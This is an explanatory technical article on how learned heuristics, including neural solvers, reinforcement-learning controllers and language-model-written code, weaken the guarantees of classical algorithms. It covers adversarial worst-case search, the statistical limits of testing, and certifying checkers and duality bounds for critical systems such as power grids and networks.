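# Certifying learned heuristics that replace provably correct algorithms in critical systems

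## What guarantees do classical algorithms give, and what is replacing them?

Many critical systems depend on algorithms that make the same kind of decision repeatedly. A scheduler assigns jobs to computers, a router picks a path for a data packet, a grid operator's software chooses which power stations will run tomorrow, and a controller adjusts a valve many times a second. Where possible, engineers have chosen algorithms with a guarantee, which is a statement proved to hold for every input in a stated set. Unlike a test, a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried.

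Learned heuristics are now replacing classical algorithms for some of these decisions. A learned heuristic is a decision rule produced by training or automated search, with no proof of how well it performs on every input. It may be a neural network or a few lines of code. It is often faster than the older method, or better on average, but it is hard to certify because certifiers must find evidence that can substitute for the missing proof.

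### The guarantees at stake

An answer is feasible if it satisfies every hard constraint of the problem, even if it is not the best one. For example, a feasible school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. An answer is optimal if it is feasible and no other feasible answer is better, such as the shortest road route between two towns. When finding an optimal answer takes too much computing, an algorithm may instead have an approximation ratio, a proved limit on how much worse than the best its answer can be. A route planner with a ratio of 2 never returns a route more than twice as long as the shortest.

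An algorithm is complete if it finds an answer whenever one exists. For example, searching every drawer in the house will find lost keys if they are in one, while checking only the usual drawers may miss them. A worst-case running time is a limit on how long an algorithm can take, whatever the input. Looking up a name in an alphabetical list of a million names by repeatedly halving the list takes at most 20 steps.

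Stability is a property of controllers, such as a car's cruise control. A stable one brings the car back to its set speed after a hill, while an unstable one overshoots and swings wider each time. Repeatability means that the same input gives the same output, as on a pocket calculator. *Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost, 2018) points out that a new version of a numerical library, or asynchronous computing on graphics processors, can change the results of a program meant to be deterministic.

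Losing some of these guarantees is more dangerous than losing others. A poor approximation ratio mostly costs money, but an infeasible power schedule can overload a line and an unstable controller can wreck the machine it controls.

### First-fit, a simple rule with a proof

Even a simple algorithm can have a guarantee. In bin packing, items of various sizes must go into as few bins of equal capacity as possible, like parcels into vans or computing jobs onto servers. First-fit takes the items as they arrive and puts each into the first bin with room for it, opening a new bin only when no open bin has room. Jeffrey Ullman showed in 1971 that this rule never uses more than 1.7 times the optimal number of bins, plus three extra bins. Later work reduced the surplus, and Dósa and Sgall (2013), in *First Fit bin packing*, proved that 1.7 times the optimum is always enough.

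The factor of 1.7 in first-fit's guarantee cannot be lowered, as an example with bins of capacity 101 shows. The items arrive from smallest to largest: seven of size 6, seven of size 10, three of size 16, ten of size 34 and ten of size 51. First-fit puts the items of size 16 or less in two bins, the 34s in five bins of two, and each 51 in its own bin, for a total of 17. The optimal packing uses 10 bins, each filled exactly by a 51, a 34, and either a 16 or a 10 and a 6.

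The core of the proof is a weight assigned to each item. If bins have capacity 1, an item's weight is 6/5 of its size plus a bonus. The bonus is zero for sizes up to 1/6, rises linearly to 0.1 at size 1/3, stays at 0.1 up to size 1/2, and is 0.4 for anything larger. The items in a bin can have a total weight of at most 1.7, because their sizes contribute at most 1.2 and their bonuses at most 0.5. The total weight of the input is therefore at most 1.7 times the optimal number of bins.

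First-fit's bins, with at most three exceptions, weigh at least 1 on average. Suppose first-fit fills a bin only to 5/6 − x. Two items in a later bin did not fit into the gap, so each is larger than 1/6 + x and carries a bonus of at least 3x/5. Together, those bonuses make up for the 6x/5 of weight that the earlier bin lacks. So the number of first-fit bins, minus three, is at most 1.7 times the optimum. Ullman proved this bound, and Dósa and Sgall needed a much finer analysis to remove the additive 3.

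The proof that first-fit's ratio is 1.7 applies only to the problem as stated. According to *Online Bin Packing with Dispatch Deadlines* (2026), the ratio becomes exactly 16/7, about 2.29, when bins have dispatch deadlines. *Dynamic Bin Packing of Unit Fractions Items*, by Chan, Lam and Wong, shows that the ratio lies between 2.45 and 2.4942 when items leave as well as arrive and have sizes such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Computing jobs leave when they finish, so the 1.7 ratio does not apply to a cluster of servers.

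*A Tight 2-Approximation Algorithm for the Bin Packing Problem with Setups* (2025) restates the classical result that no algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size can guarantee a ratio below 1.5, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If two bins suffice, using a third makes the ratio 1.5, so an algorithm with a lower guarantee would always have to find the two-bin packing. It could then tell whether any list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. That problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for thousands of others.

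### Why operators switch

Exact algorithms exist for packing, routing and scheduling, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with problem size, and operators can rarely wait that long. In electricity, the unit commitment problem is to decide which generators to run each hour to meet demand at the lowest cost. Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed (2019), in *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems*, report that the operator of one large North American market has three or four hours to produce a schedule and must solve the problem several times in that window. Solving a large instance takes about 20 minutes. A faster method would let the operator use a more detailed model of the grid.

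The other attraction of learned heuristics is that they can be fitted to the problems a particular user faces. Bengio and colleagues imagine a delivery company in Montreal that plans a round of customers every day. The company only needs to solve its own routing problems, which share a street grid and a typical spread of customers that a general algorithm ignores. Measurements on computer caches also support fitting heuristics to local conditions. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) tested 17 rules for choosing what to delete from a full cache on 106 recorded workloads, and no rule was the best on even half of them. Writing a new rule by hand for each workload is slow, so people want to automate it.

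### Four kinds of replacement

The most radical replacement is a neural network that outputs the whole answer. Researchers have trained such networks for AC optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that respect the physics and limits of an electricity grid. The network does a bounded amount of arithmetic, so its running time is short and predictable. But Bengio and colleagues warn that it gives no guarantee of optimality and only weak guarantees of feasibility, because training encourages outputs that resemble good examples without forcing them to satisfy the constraints. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, 2026) cites a network for unit commitment whose raw schedules were feasible in only 31.6% of cases. Adding a repair step and a conventional solver after the network raised the figure to 100%.

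A more cautious design puts a learned part inside an exact algorithm, usually branch and bound. Branch and bound first drops the requirement that decisions be whole numbers, so that a generator may be "half on". This makes the problem easy and yields a lower limit on the cost. The algorithm then picks one fractional decision, splits the problem into a branch with that generator off and a branch with it on, and repeats. It discards any branch whose lower limit exceeds the cost of the best complete answer so far. A network can safely choose which decision to split on, because a bad choice may greatly slow the search, but the search still ends at an optimum if it runs to completion. *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) trains a network to make this choice by imitating a good but slow hand-made branching rule.

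Bengio and colleagues write that an algorithm with a learned component stays exact only if every option open to that component is valid. Their counter-example is a tree search in which a learned model estimates the lower bounds. An estimate that is too high makes the search discard a branch that may contain the optimum. Xavier and colleagues' results give an idea of how much speed is lost by insisting on exactness. Their predictions sped up unit commitment 4.3 times with the optimality guarantee intact. One of these predictions was a warm start, a schedule that the solver starts from but can abandon. When predictions also confined the search to a region where the optimum probably lies, the speed-up rose to 10.2 times and the guarantee was lost, although the team observed no loss of quality in its tests.

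Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. It suits controllers because each decision changes the situation for the next. Control theory can often prove a classical controller stable from a mathematical model of the system, but a trained policy comes with a record of rewards rather than such a proof. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen et al., 2025) mentions a learned controller of network traffic whose use of the available bandwidth may drop suddenly and fail to recover.

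Designers can enforce some constraints by blocking illegal actions. Pramita and O'Sullivan did this when scheduling 51 generators over 72 hours, so that no agent could, for instance, switch a unit off before its minimum running time was up. No comparable mechanism limited the cost, and agents that learned from scratch ran about twice as many generators as the optimal schedule, at 39–64% higher cost. Pramita and O'Sullivan attribute the excess to the training method, which picks each generator's action partly at random, so agents learn to keep spare generators running in case one is randomly shut down. The surplus remained when training ended.

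The newest replacement is code written by a language model, and Google already uses a heuristic of this kind in Borg, the system that assigns jobs to its servers. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced the method with a system named FunSearch. For bin packing, the language model writes only a function that scores each bin with room for the item, and a fixed program puts the item in the bin with the highest score. An evaluator tests each version of the function on sample inputs, and the best versions go into the prompt for the next round. On the benchmark set with the most items, the resulting rule used 2.47% more bins than a lower bound on the optimum, compared with 5.23% for first-fit and 4.94% for best-fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin with room.

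The fixed program keeps every packing feasible, but the bound of 1.7 no longer holds. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, print the code of one FunSearch rule and observe that it never places an item where between 7 and 21 units would remain free. If bins have capacity 150, as in the rule's training, and every item has size 67, two items in a bin would leave 16 units free. The rule avoids this, so it opens a new bin for every item and uses twice the optimal number. First-fit packs the items in pairs. The training items ranged in size from 20 to 100, so 67 is not unusual.

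"Lost" in the table means that no proof remains. The property may still hold on most inputs.

| Guarantee | Network outputs the whole answer | Learned part inside an exact algorithm | Reinforcement-learning controller | Code from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Lost, unless a later step checks or repairs the answer | Kept if every option open to the learned part is valid | Kept only for constraints that the design enforces on each action | Kept if trusted code around it enforces the constraints |
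| Optimality or ratio | Lost | Kept if every option is valid; lost if predictions cut away part of the search | Lost | Lost until somebody proves a bound for that code |
| Completeness | Lost | Kept if every option is valid | Lost | Lost, unless a complete search surrounds it |
| Worst-case running time | Kept, and usually short | Still exponential | Kept for each single decision | Lost, unless the programming language rules out endless loops |
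| Stability | Lost where the output steers a system | Depends on the controller that uses the answer | Lost without a separate proof | Lost where the code steers a system |
| Repeatability | Kept only with fixed software and hardware | Kept only with fixed software and hardware; time limits can also change the answer | Lost if the policy acts at random or goes on learning | Kept if the code is deterministic |

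The entry on endless loops reflects a design choice by Dwivedula and colleagues. They make the language model write in a restricted language without unbounded loops or direct access to memory, so every valid program provably finishes. This proof about how the code executes doesn't show whether its decisions are good.

### What the old method guaranteed

An entry of "lost" in the table applies only where the old method had the guarantee, and many methods in use are heuristics without one. Saxena and colleagues list failures of the hand-written rules in today's operating systems, which can take up to 500 milliseconds to allocate a large block of memory and can leave processor cores idle while tasks wait. Replacing one of these rules with a learned one sacrifices no proven guarantee, but engineers lose a rule they can read and whose faults they know from long experience. Saxena and colleagues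 also remark that practitioners hold learned policies to a stricter standard than hand-written ones. This is partly justified, because a reward function may omit a bad outcome that nobody thought of, and an update to the surrounding system can make the training data stale.

In power scheduling, operators stop the conventional solver once it has proved that the schedule is within about 0.1% of the optimum. The solver's proof of feasibility covers only the transmission limits that operators include, and Xavier and colleagues note that they choose these partly from experience. In bin packing, Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that rules with strong worst-case bounds often do poorly in practice, which is why first-fit and best-fit remain the common choices.

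A learned method should therefore be compared with the method it actually replaces, and with any simple rule that could do the same job. Compared with an exact solver, Pramita and O'Sullivan's agents might look like a fast approximation that gives up a lot for speed. But Pramita and O'Sullivan also tested a merit-order rule, which switches generators on in a fixed order of cost. It came within 1.6–7% of the optimum, or 10–24% after a penalty for unmet demand. Like the agents, the rule has no proved ratio, but it needs no training.

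## How far can a learned heuristic fall below its average?

A heuristic can have a good average and still do very badly on some problems, as FunSearch's rules for bin packing did. Suppose a heuristic falls 0.5% short of the optimum on 999 problems and 50% short on one more. Its average shortfall is only about 0.55%. A proved worst-case ratio would limit the shortfall on that one problem. Without a proof, someone has to search for the bad cases.

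### Small changes that mislead a solver

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, searched for bad cases in two classic problems. One was satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a set true, where a clause is a statement such as "A or B or not C". Testing a network on an altered problem requires knowing the right answer to that problem, which may take exponential time to compute. They avoided this computation by starting from a problem with a known solution. They added and deleted terms but always left each clause with at least one term that the known solution makes true, so the altered problem was certain to be satisfiable too.

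NeuroSAT is a neural network that predicts whether a problem is satisfiable. When an optimiser selected the alterations most likely to mislead it, changing 0.2% of the terms was enough to make it miss more than half of the satisfiable problems. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so a test with random noise would have made the network look robust.

The other problem was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The team placed each new city where a detour between two particular neighbours on the best route would add less distance than a detour anywhere else, so the best new route was the old one plus that detour. Adding five cities pushed one network's routes to more than 2% above the shortest length. A simple hand-written rule that builds the route by inserting the farthest city next comes within 2.3% on unaltered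 problems, so the network had lost most of its advantage.

No critical system depended on these small research networks. But in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in POMO, a later and stronger network for planning routes.

### Learned traffic engineering

The operator of a large network has to split the traffic between each pair of sites over several paths without overloading any link. This task, called traffic engineering, can take too long to solve exactly on a big network. In *LMTE*, Yuan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) built a solver around a language model. When they added random fluctuations to the traffic, with up to 30 times the natural variance, the solver's performance fell by no more than 5%.

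A targeted search gave very different results. In *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026) trained LMTE on 20,000 artificial traffic patterns for B4, a Google network, until it scored above 99.5% on unseen patterns. They then attacked it with LENS, a tool that needs no access to the language model's internals. LENS uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy, which edits the traffic demands step by step. The reward is the gap between the traffic that an optimal solver can route and the traffic that LMTE routes. After a rough first search, LENS replaces each demand in turn with other values to measure how much the gap depends on it. It then freezes the demands that affect the gap most and keeps adjusting the others.

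LENS found a traffic pattern on which LMTE fell short of the optimum by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. Such a pattern may include demands that never occur in practice, so Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the search with each demand capped at the largest in the training data and total demand capped at the largest total. The gap was still 15.4%. For Teal, a solver that combines a smaller neural network with a repair step, the gaps were 64.7% without the limits and 9.4% with them, although Teal too had scored above 99.5% in ordinary tests. The limited search is more useful to an operator, though it still allows combinations of demands that real users might never produce.

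The results were similar for a language model that divides 200 graphics processors among computing jobs. The model never fell more than 4 units of throughput below the optimum on its test problems, but LENS found a problem close to the training data where the model fell more than 100 units short.

Hand-written rules for traffic engineering also perform badly on some inputs. Demand pinning, for example, sends every small demand along its shortest path and optimises only the large ones. Its logic is simple enough to write as equations, so an analysis tool called MetaOpt can compute its worst gap and prove that no input produces a larger one. LENS eventually reached the same gap without using the equations, which is some evidence that it searches well, at least on a simple target. Nobody has a comparable proof for LMTE or Teal, so their true worst gaps may be larger than the ones LENS found.

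Learned solvers can also do badly without an adversary under distribution shift, when the inputs met in use differ from those seen in training. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) found that DOTE, a learned solver, did about as well on randomly chosen demands as a method that does not learn from past traffic, but fell behind on the demands least like its training data. *A Fast Solver-Free Algorithm for Traffic Engineering in Large-Scale Data Center Network* (2025) found that Teal and a variant of DOTE declined clearly as random fluctuations grew, while two methods based on conventional solvers stayed fairly steady. *Geminet* (2025) reports a marked decline in DOTE when link capacities change, because DOTE assumes a fixed network. Each paper promotes a rival method, and its tests may have been chosen to favour that method. Still, all three found the weakness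 in conditions unlike the training data, as one would expect.

### Searching for regret

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next, so testers have to search over sequences of conditions rather than single inputs such as traffic patterns. They also need a fair standard, because a search for low scores tends to find network outages in which every controller fails.

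Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, solve the second problem by searching for high regret, which is the gap between what a policy achieved and the best achievable under the same conditions. During an outage nobody can do well, so regret is small. Their system, REGUARD, works as follows:

1. A search policy picks the next network condition, such as the bandwidth or the rate of packet loss, within limits that the operator chooses.
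2. REGUARD runs the learned controller and a portfolio of reference methods under exactly the same conditions. Each has its own queues, so none can disturb another.
3. The search policy's reward is the best reference score minus the learned controller's score. Over many runs, it learns to produce sequences with high regret.

The team tested three controllers that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Sage sets how fast a computer sends data into a network (congestion control). Pensieve picks the picture quality for each piece of a streamed video, and Park assigns jobs to ten servers of different speeds.

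The reference methods for Sage were three conventional congestion controllers, BBR, Cubic and NewReno. For Park they were three simple rules, one of which sends each job to the server that would finish it soonest. Pensieve's reference was harder to match because it tries every sequence of quality settings for the next few pieces of video, using the actual future bandwidth. No real controller has this information, so some of Pensieve's regret may be unavoidable.

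On normal network recordings, Sage was on average 1.7% worse than the best reference, and Park 0.3% worse. In the scenarios that REGUARD found, the average gaps were 63.8% for Sage and 43.5% for Park. Hè and colleagues describe the losses of all three controllers as 43–64%, but that range comes from Sage and Park alone. They measured the gap for the third controller, Pensieve, on a logarithmic scale, where it rose from 1.09 to 4.84, which is a more than 5,000-fold increase on the original scale.

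Sage failed most strikingly on a fast link that occasionally lost packets. BBR kept sending at close to the link's capacity, while Sage slowed down sharply after the losses and achieved 94% less throughput. Sage was also slow to recover from a sudden drop in bandwidth. In one scenario, the link fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, and both controllers cut the amount of data in transit. BBR returned to half its earlier level within 50 milliseconds, but Sage took more than nine seconds.

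Park's learned heuristic failed in a simpler way. It sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6% under normal workloads, even though at least one fast server was idle for 98% of its decisions.

These are performance losses. A slow download or a late job endangers people only if a critical system depends on it.

### Why the search gives only a lower bound

Hè and colleagues write that REGUARD "certifies" a lower bound on the worst-case gap. The best possible method does at least as well as the best reference method, so the true regret in a scenario is at least the measured regret. The operator's limits allow that scenario, so the worst case over all allowed scenarios is at least as bad. Apart from measurement noise, the average of 63.8% therefore means that Sage's worst case is at least 63.8%.

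A safety argument needs the opposite, an upper bound on how bad things can get. Hè and colleagues do prove a theorem that resembles one:

worst-case regret ≤ regret in the scenario found + ε + δ

Here ε is the amount by which the search missed the highest measurable regret, and δ is the amount by which the best reference falls short of the best possible method in the true worst case. If both were proven to be small, finding only a small regret would be reassuring. But ε depends on how well the reinforcement-learning search went, and Hè and colleagues say they do not claim that any particular algorithm reaches a given ε. A search that finds no large regret therefore does not show whether the controller is good or the search was poor.

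A search for bad cases can miss worse ones. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate adversary against each of six congestion controllers, then tried every adversary on every controller. The adversary trained against TCP LP, a hand-written controller that gives way to other traffic, lowered its use of the available bandwidth from 86% to 75%. The adversary trained against a different controller, Canopy, lowered TCP LP's use to 56%, so the search aimed at TCP LP had missed conditions that caused almost three times the drop.

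The same experiment shows that hand-written controllers are not always more robust than learned ones. Under the most harmful bandwidth patterns, the two learned controllers lost 7 and 12 percentage points of bandwidth use, while the four hand-written ones lost 17 to 30. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written controllers' rigid rules, which respond less precisely to changes in bandwidth.

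This does not contradict the results for Sage, because Chen and colleagues compared each controller with its own performance under random bandwidth, whereas REGUARD compares a controller with the best alternative. Chen and colleagues' adversaries also changed only the bandwidth, while Sage's worst failure involved packet loss. Neither of the learned controllers they tested was a plain neural network. Orca adjusts an ordinary congestion controller from time to time, and Canopy's developers used formal verification during training. Robustness therefore seems to depend on the particular controller and the kind of disturbance.

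### Repairing the failures

Fine-tuning Sage, which means training it further on the scenarios where it failed, recovered only part of the lost throughput and worsened its performance on normal benchmarks. Across the retraining methods Hè and colleagues tried, the gap on normal recordings grew by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, and to about 15 times its former size for Sage. They explain that a network uses the same weights for all inputs, so a change that makes Sage send more aggressively on a lossy link also changes its behaviour elsewhere.

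Retraining has worked better in other cases. Chen and colleagues raised Orca's bandwidth use under attack from 85% to 92%, and its normal performance changed by less than 1%. Zhou and colleagues found that training a single routing network on crafted problems made it worse at ordinary ones, but that several networks trained together could improve on both. Extra training on altered problems raised NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack only from 50% to 54%. So a developer who retrains a network to fix one failure has to test it again on everything else.

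REGUARD adds simple rules that correct the controller's decisions without changing its neural network. For each scenario with high regret, it compares the controller's actions with those of the best reference and labels the risky moments "back off" or "push harder". A rule-learning program then looks for combinations of thresholds, taken from normal operation, that predict the label from the controller's observations. For example, one rule for Sage applies when packet loss has jumped into its top 5% and the delivery rate is in its lowest 10%, but delay is still in its lowest 25%. Low delay suggests that the link is not congested, so the rule makes Sage send faster. If no rule applies, the controller's decision is left unchanged.

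The first set of rules removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. It also reduced the small gaps on normal recordings by 19–36%. Hè and colleagues then searched again on the repaired controllers and learned new rules from the results. After three rounds, Sage's average gap in the scenarios found fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. The rules are also quick to evaluate. With them, Sage's decisions took about half of the 10 milliseconds available, up from 41%.

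The repair is weaker against failures that REGUARD did not search for. On scenarios from another search method, Indago, the rules removed only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's. The rules come from examples and have no proof of correctness, so a rule that raises Sage's sending rate might apply when it should not. The 3.8% figure is again only a lower bound on the repaired controller's worst case.

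### How much testing a small failure rate needs

Certifiers want evidence that potentially dangerous failures are extremely rare. Testing can supply it, but the amount of testing needed grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

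(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. With 3,000 trials, that bound is about 1 in 1,000.

The same calculation works for hours of operation. To support a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours, a system must run without failing for about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 34 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

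This bound holds only if the trials resemble real use, so it no longer applies after a distribution shift. It also limits how often failures happen, not how bad they are. That is why the scheduler for graphics processors could have a nearly perfect test record and still fall 100 units short on a problem that LENS found. Such problems may be too rare to appear in a random test set.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made the classic argument that testing cannot feasibly confirm very low failure rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered systems whose chance of failure must be about one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

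Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For one experimental program, this implied that testers would have to find and remove 23 bugs, and that the last alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

The other way is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will almost never fail together. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that failures are independent takes as long as showing that one program is reliable. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. Networks that learn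 from the same data could also fail on the same inputs, so voting among them has the same problem.

Later writers on software reliability agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, states that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

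The limits of testing apply to all software, but engineers can supplement tests of a conventional algorithm with a proof or a close reading of the code. A learned heuristic often has little besides its test record, so those limits matter more.

### What simulation and targeted search can add

Much of the testing can take place in simulation. Ten thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours of testing in 125 days.

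Butler and Finelli accept that faster testing helps some systems. The time needed depends on how often a system makes a decision and how long it takes to test one. They assume a tenth of a second per test and the same target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that decides ten times a second then needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that decides once a day needs only 1.32 years. Faster testing could therefore help with software that draws up a daily power schedule, but not with a flight controller. Butler and Finelli add that slow systems usually do more computing per decision, and that testers must also work out whether each answer is right. If every test of a power schedule required a conventional solver to run for 20 minutes, the 1.32 years would become about 16,000 years of computing on one machine.

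When the test hours are simulated, the 3/n bound also applies only to the failure rate in the simulator. If a real grid suffers some combination of faults once in 10 million hours and the simulator leaves it out, no amount of simulation will show how the controller responds. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the testers would have to know that all such omissions together cause failures less often than that, and real data cannot confirm this in any reasonable time. Retraining adds a further difficulty because the new network is a different program, so the old network's failure-free hours are not direct evidence about it.

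Targeted search finds failures with far fewer trials, as LENS and REGUARD did. But it picks conditions for the harm they do, regardless of how often they occur. Its trials are therefore not a random sample of real use, so the 3/n bound does not apply when a search finds no failures. When a search does find a failure, testers cannot estimate its rate without knowing how often the harmful conditions arise in practice, and data on rare conditions are scarce. A search can thus give an operator good reason to reject or repair a heuristic, but only weak evidence that the heuristic is safe.

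## Can each answer be checked before it is used?

Testing estimates how often a learned heuristic fails. An operator can do without that estimate if a small trusted program, called a checker, examines every answer before anyone acts on it. Unusual inputs may then cause more rejections, but wrong answers do no harm. How well this works depends on what a small program can confirm and what happens after a rejection.

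### Certifying algorithms

Some answers are easy to check directly. A program can confirm that a timetable is feasible just by going through the constraints one by one. Other answers need a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simple program confirm that the answer is right. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues call an algorithm "certifying" if it delivers a certificate with every answer, and they knew of more than a hundred such algorithms when they wrote *Certifying Algorithms* (2010).

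Two of the team, Mehlhorn and Näher, took up the idea because of a bug. In 1991 they added a program to their software library, LEDA, that tests whether a network can be drawn without lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing that did it. The algorithm had been proved correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in coding it. The corrected program supports each answer by returning either a layout without crossings or a part of the network that makes such a layout impossible. Such certificates protect against faulty code as well as faulty methods, so they suit neural networks as well as hand-written programs.

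Suppose that a learned router has to find the shortest route from s to t over five one-way links. The certificate is a label for each point: s = 0, a = 2, b = 3 and t = 5. The checker confirms that s has the label 0 and that every link from a point u to a point v satisfies

label(v) ≤ label(u) + length(u, v)

| Link | Length | Label at start + length | Label at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| s to a | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
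| s to b | 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 3 |
| a to b | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| b to t | 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| a to t | 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 5 |

No number in the last column exceeds the one to its left, so each link raises the label by at most the link's length. Every route from s to t starts at label 0 and ends at label 5, so its total length must be at least 5.

If the router proposes s–a–t, the checker rejects it because its length of 8 exceeds the proved minimum. It accepts s–a–b–t, whose length is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, after confirming that the three links exist and join up.

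The check does not depend on where the labels come from, so a neural network could predict them. If the network gave t the label 6, the check would fail on the link from b, because 3 + 2 is 5. If it gave t the label 4, every link would pass, but the labels would prove only that no route is shorter than 4. The operator would know that the route of length 5 is at most 1 longer than the shortest, but not whether it is the shortest.

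The check itself needs a proof, because a small detail can make it accept wrong answers. McConnell and colleagues also describe a way to check the labels without a route. It adds a requirement that every point except s have an incoming link for which the two sides of the condition are equal. If all lengths are positive, labels that pass this check are the true distances. But suppose a link of length 1 leads from s to u, and links of length 0 join u and v in both directions. Labels of 0 everywhere pass the check, although u and v are really at distance 1. Proving a checker correct is still much easier than proving a complicated solver correct, let alone a neural network.

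### Bounding a learned solver's error

The labels are an example of a dual solution. A linear program is a problem of minimising a linear cost under linear constraints, and each one has a companion problem called its dual:

original: minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b
dual: maximise b·y subject to Aᵀy = c and y ≥ 0

If x and y satisfy their own constraints, then c·x = y·(Ax) ≥ y·b. So any feasible y gives a lower limit on the cost of every feasible x, including the best one. The duality gap, c·x − y·b, therefore bounds the error of an answer x even when the optimum is unknown.

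For example, a grid needs 100 megawatts for an hour. One generator can supply up to 60 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, and another up to 100 at $50. A learned solver proposes 55 from the cheap generator and 45 from the expensive one, at a cost of $3,350. It also predicts a price of $45 per megawatt-hour, which plays the role of the dual solution. If g₁ and g₂ are the two outputs, then g₁ + g₂ = 100 and

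cost = 20g₁ + 50g₂ = 45 × 100 − 25g₁ + 5g₂ ≥ 4,500 − 25 × 60 = 3,000

No schedule can cost less than $3,000, so the proposal is at most 11.7% too expensive. The true optimum is $3,200, so it is actually 4.7% too expensive. A predicted price of $50 would have given a lower limit of exactly $3,200.

Any other price would also have given a valid limit, though perhaps a poor one. Designers use this fact to make sure that a network's lower limits are always correct. In *Optimization Learning* (2025), the network predicts only some of the dual variables, and a fixed calculation fills in the rest so that the dual constraints hold.

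*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes a solver built on this principle. One network predicts generator outputs and another predicts the dual solution. If the gap between their objective values is within a tolerance set by the user, the solver returns the predicted outputs. Otherwise it passes the problem to a conventional solver. The error therefore cannot exceed the tolerance, even though networks of this kind can have worst-case errors above 100% when their average error is below 1%.

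The tests covered 240,000 problems for each of three models of the European grid. On the largest model, with 9,241 nodes, the combined system was 925 times as fast as the conventional solver at a tolerance of 1%. The speedup depends heavily on the tolerance. A pair of networks trained to meet 1% on the smallest grid was about 1,800 times as fast as the solver at that tolerance but only 1.9 times as fast at 0.5%, because many predictions failed the stricter check.

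The guarantee applies to a simplified, linear model of the grid. This model allows overloaded lines at a very high penalty instead of forbidding them, so a neural network can easily produce an answer that counts as feasible. An operator would still have to check for overloads separately.

A statistical bound gives a weaker guarantee than a duality gap, which holds for each problem separately. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) narrows the gap between the upper and lower limits that networks predict, using their errors on a sample of problems. The narrower range holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for problems from the same source as the sample, but distribution shift can invalidate this guarantee.

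### Proofs that no answer exists

Engineers use satisfiability solvers to look for faults in circuits and software. If a solver finds that a set of clauses is satisfiable, it can supply the true and false values, and a checker puts them into each clause. "Unsatisfiable" is harder to confirm, because it is a claim about every possible choice of values. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

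1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A solver can prove that clauses 1 to 4 conflict by logging two further steps. Step 5 adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. If x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true, and clause 2 would then be false, so x must be true. Step 6 cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 is then false, which is a contradiction.

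Each proof step lists the clauses it needs, so the checker never has to search and can be small enough for researchers to prove it correct with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main track of the SAT Competition, an annual contest for satisfiability solvers, has required proof logs for about a decade.

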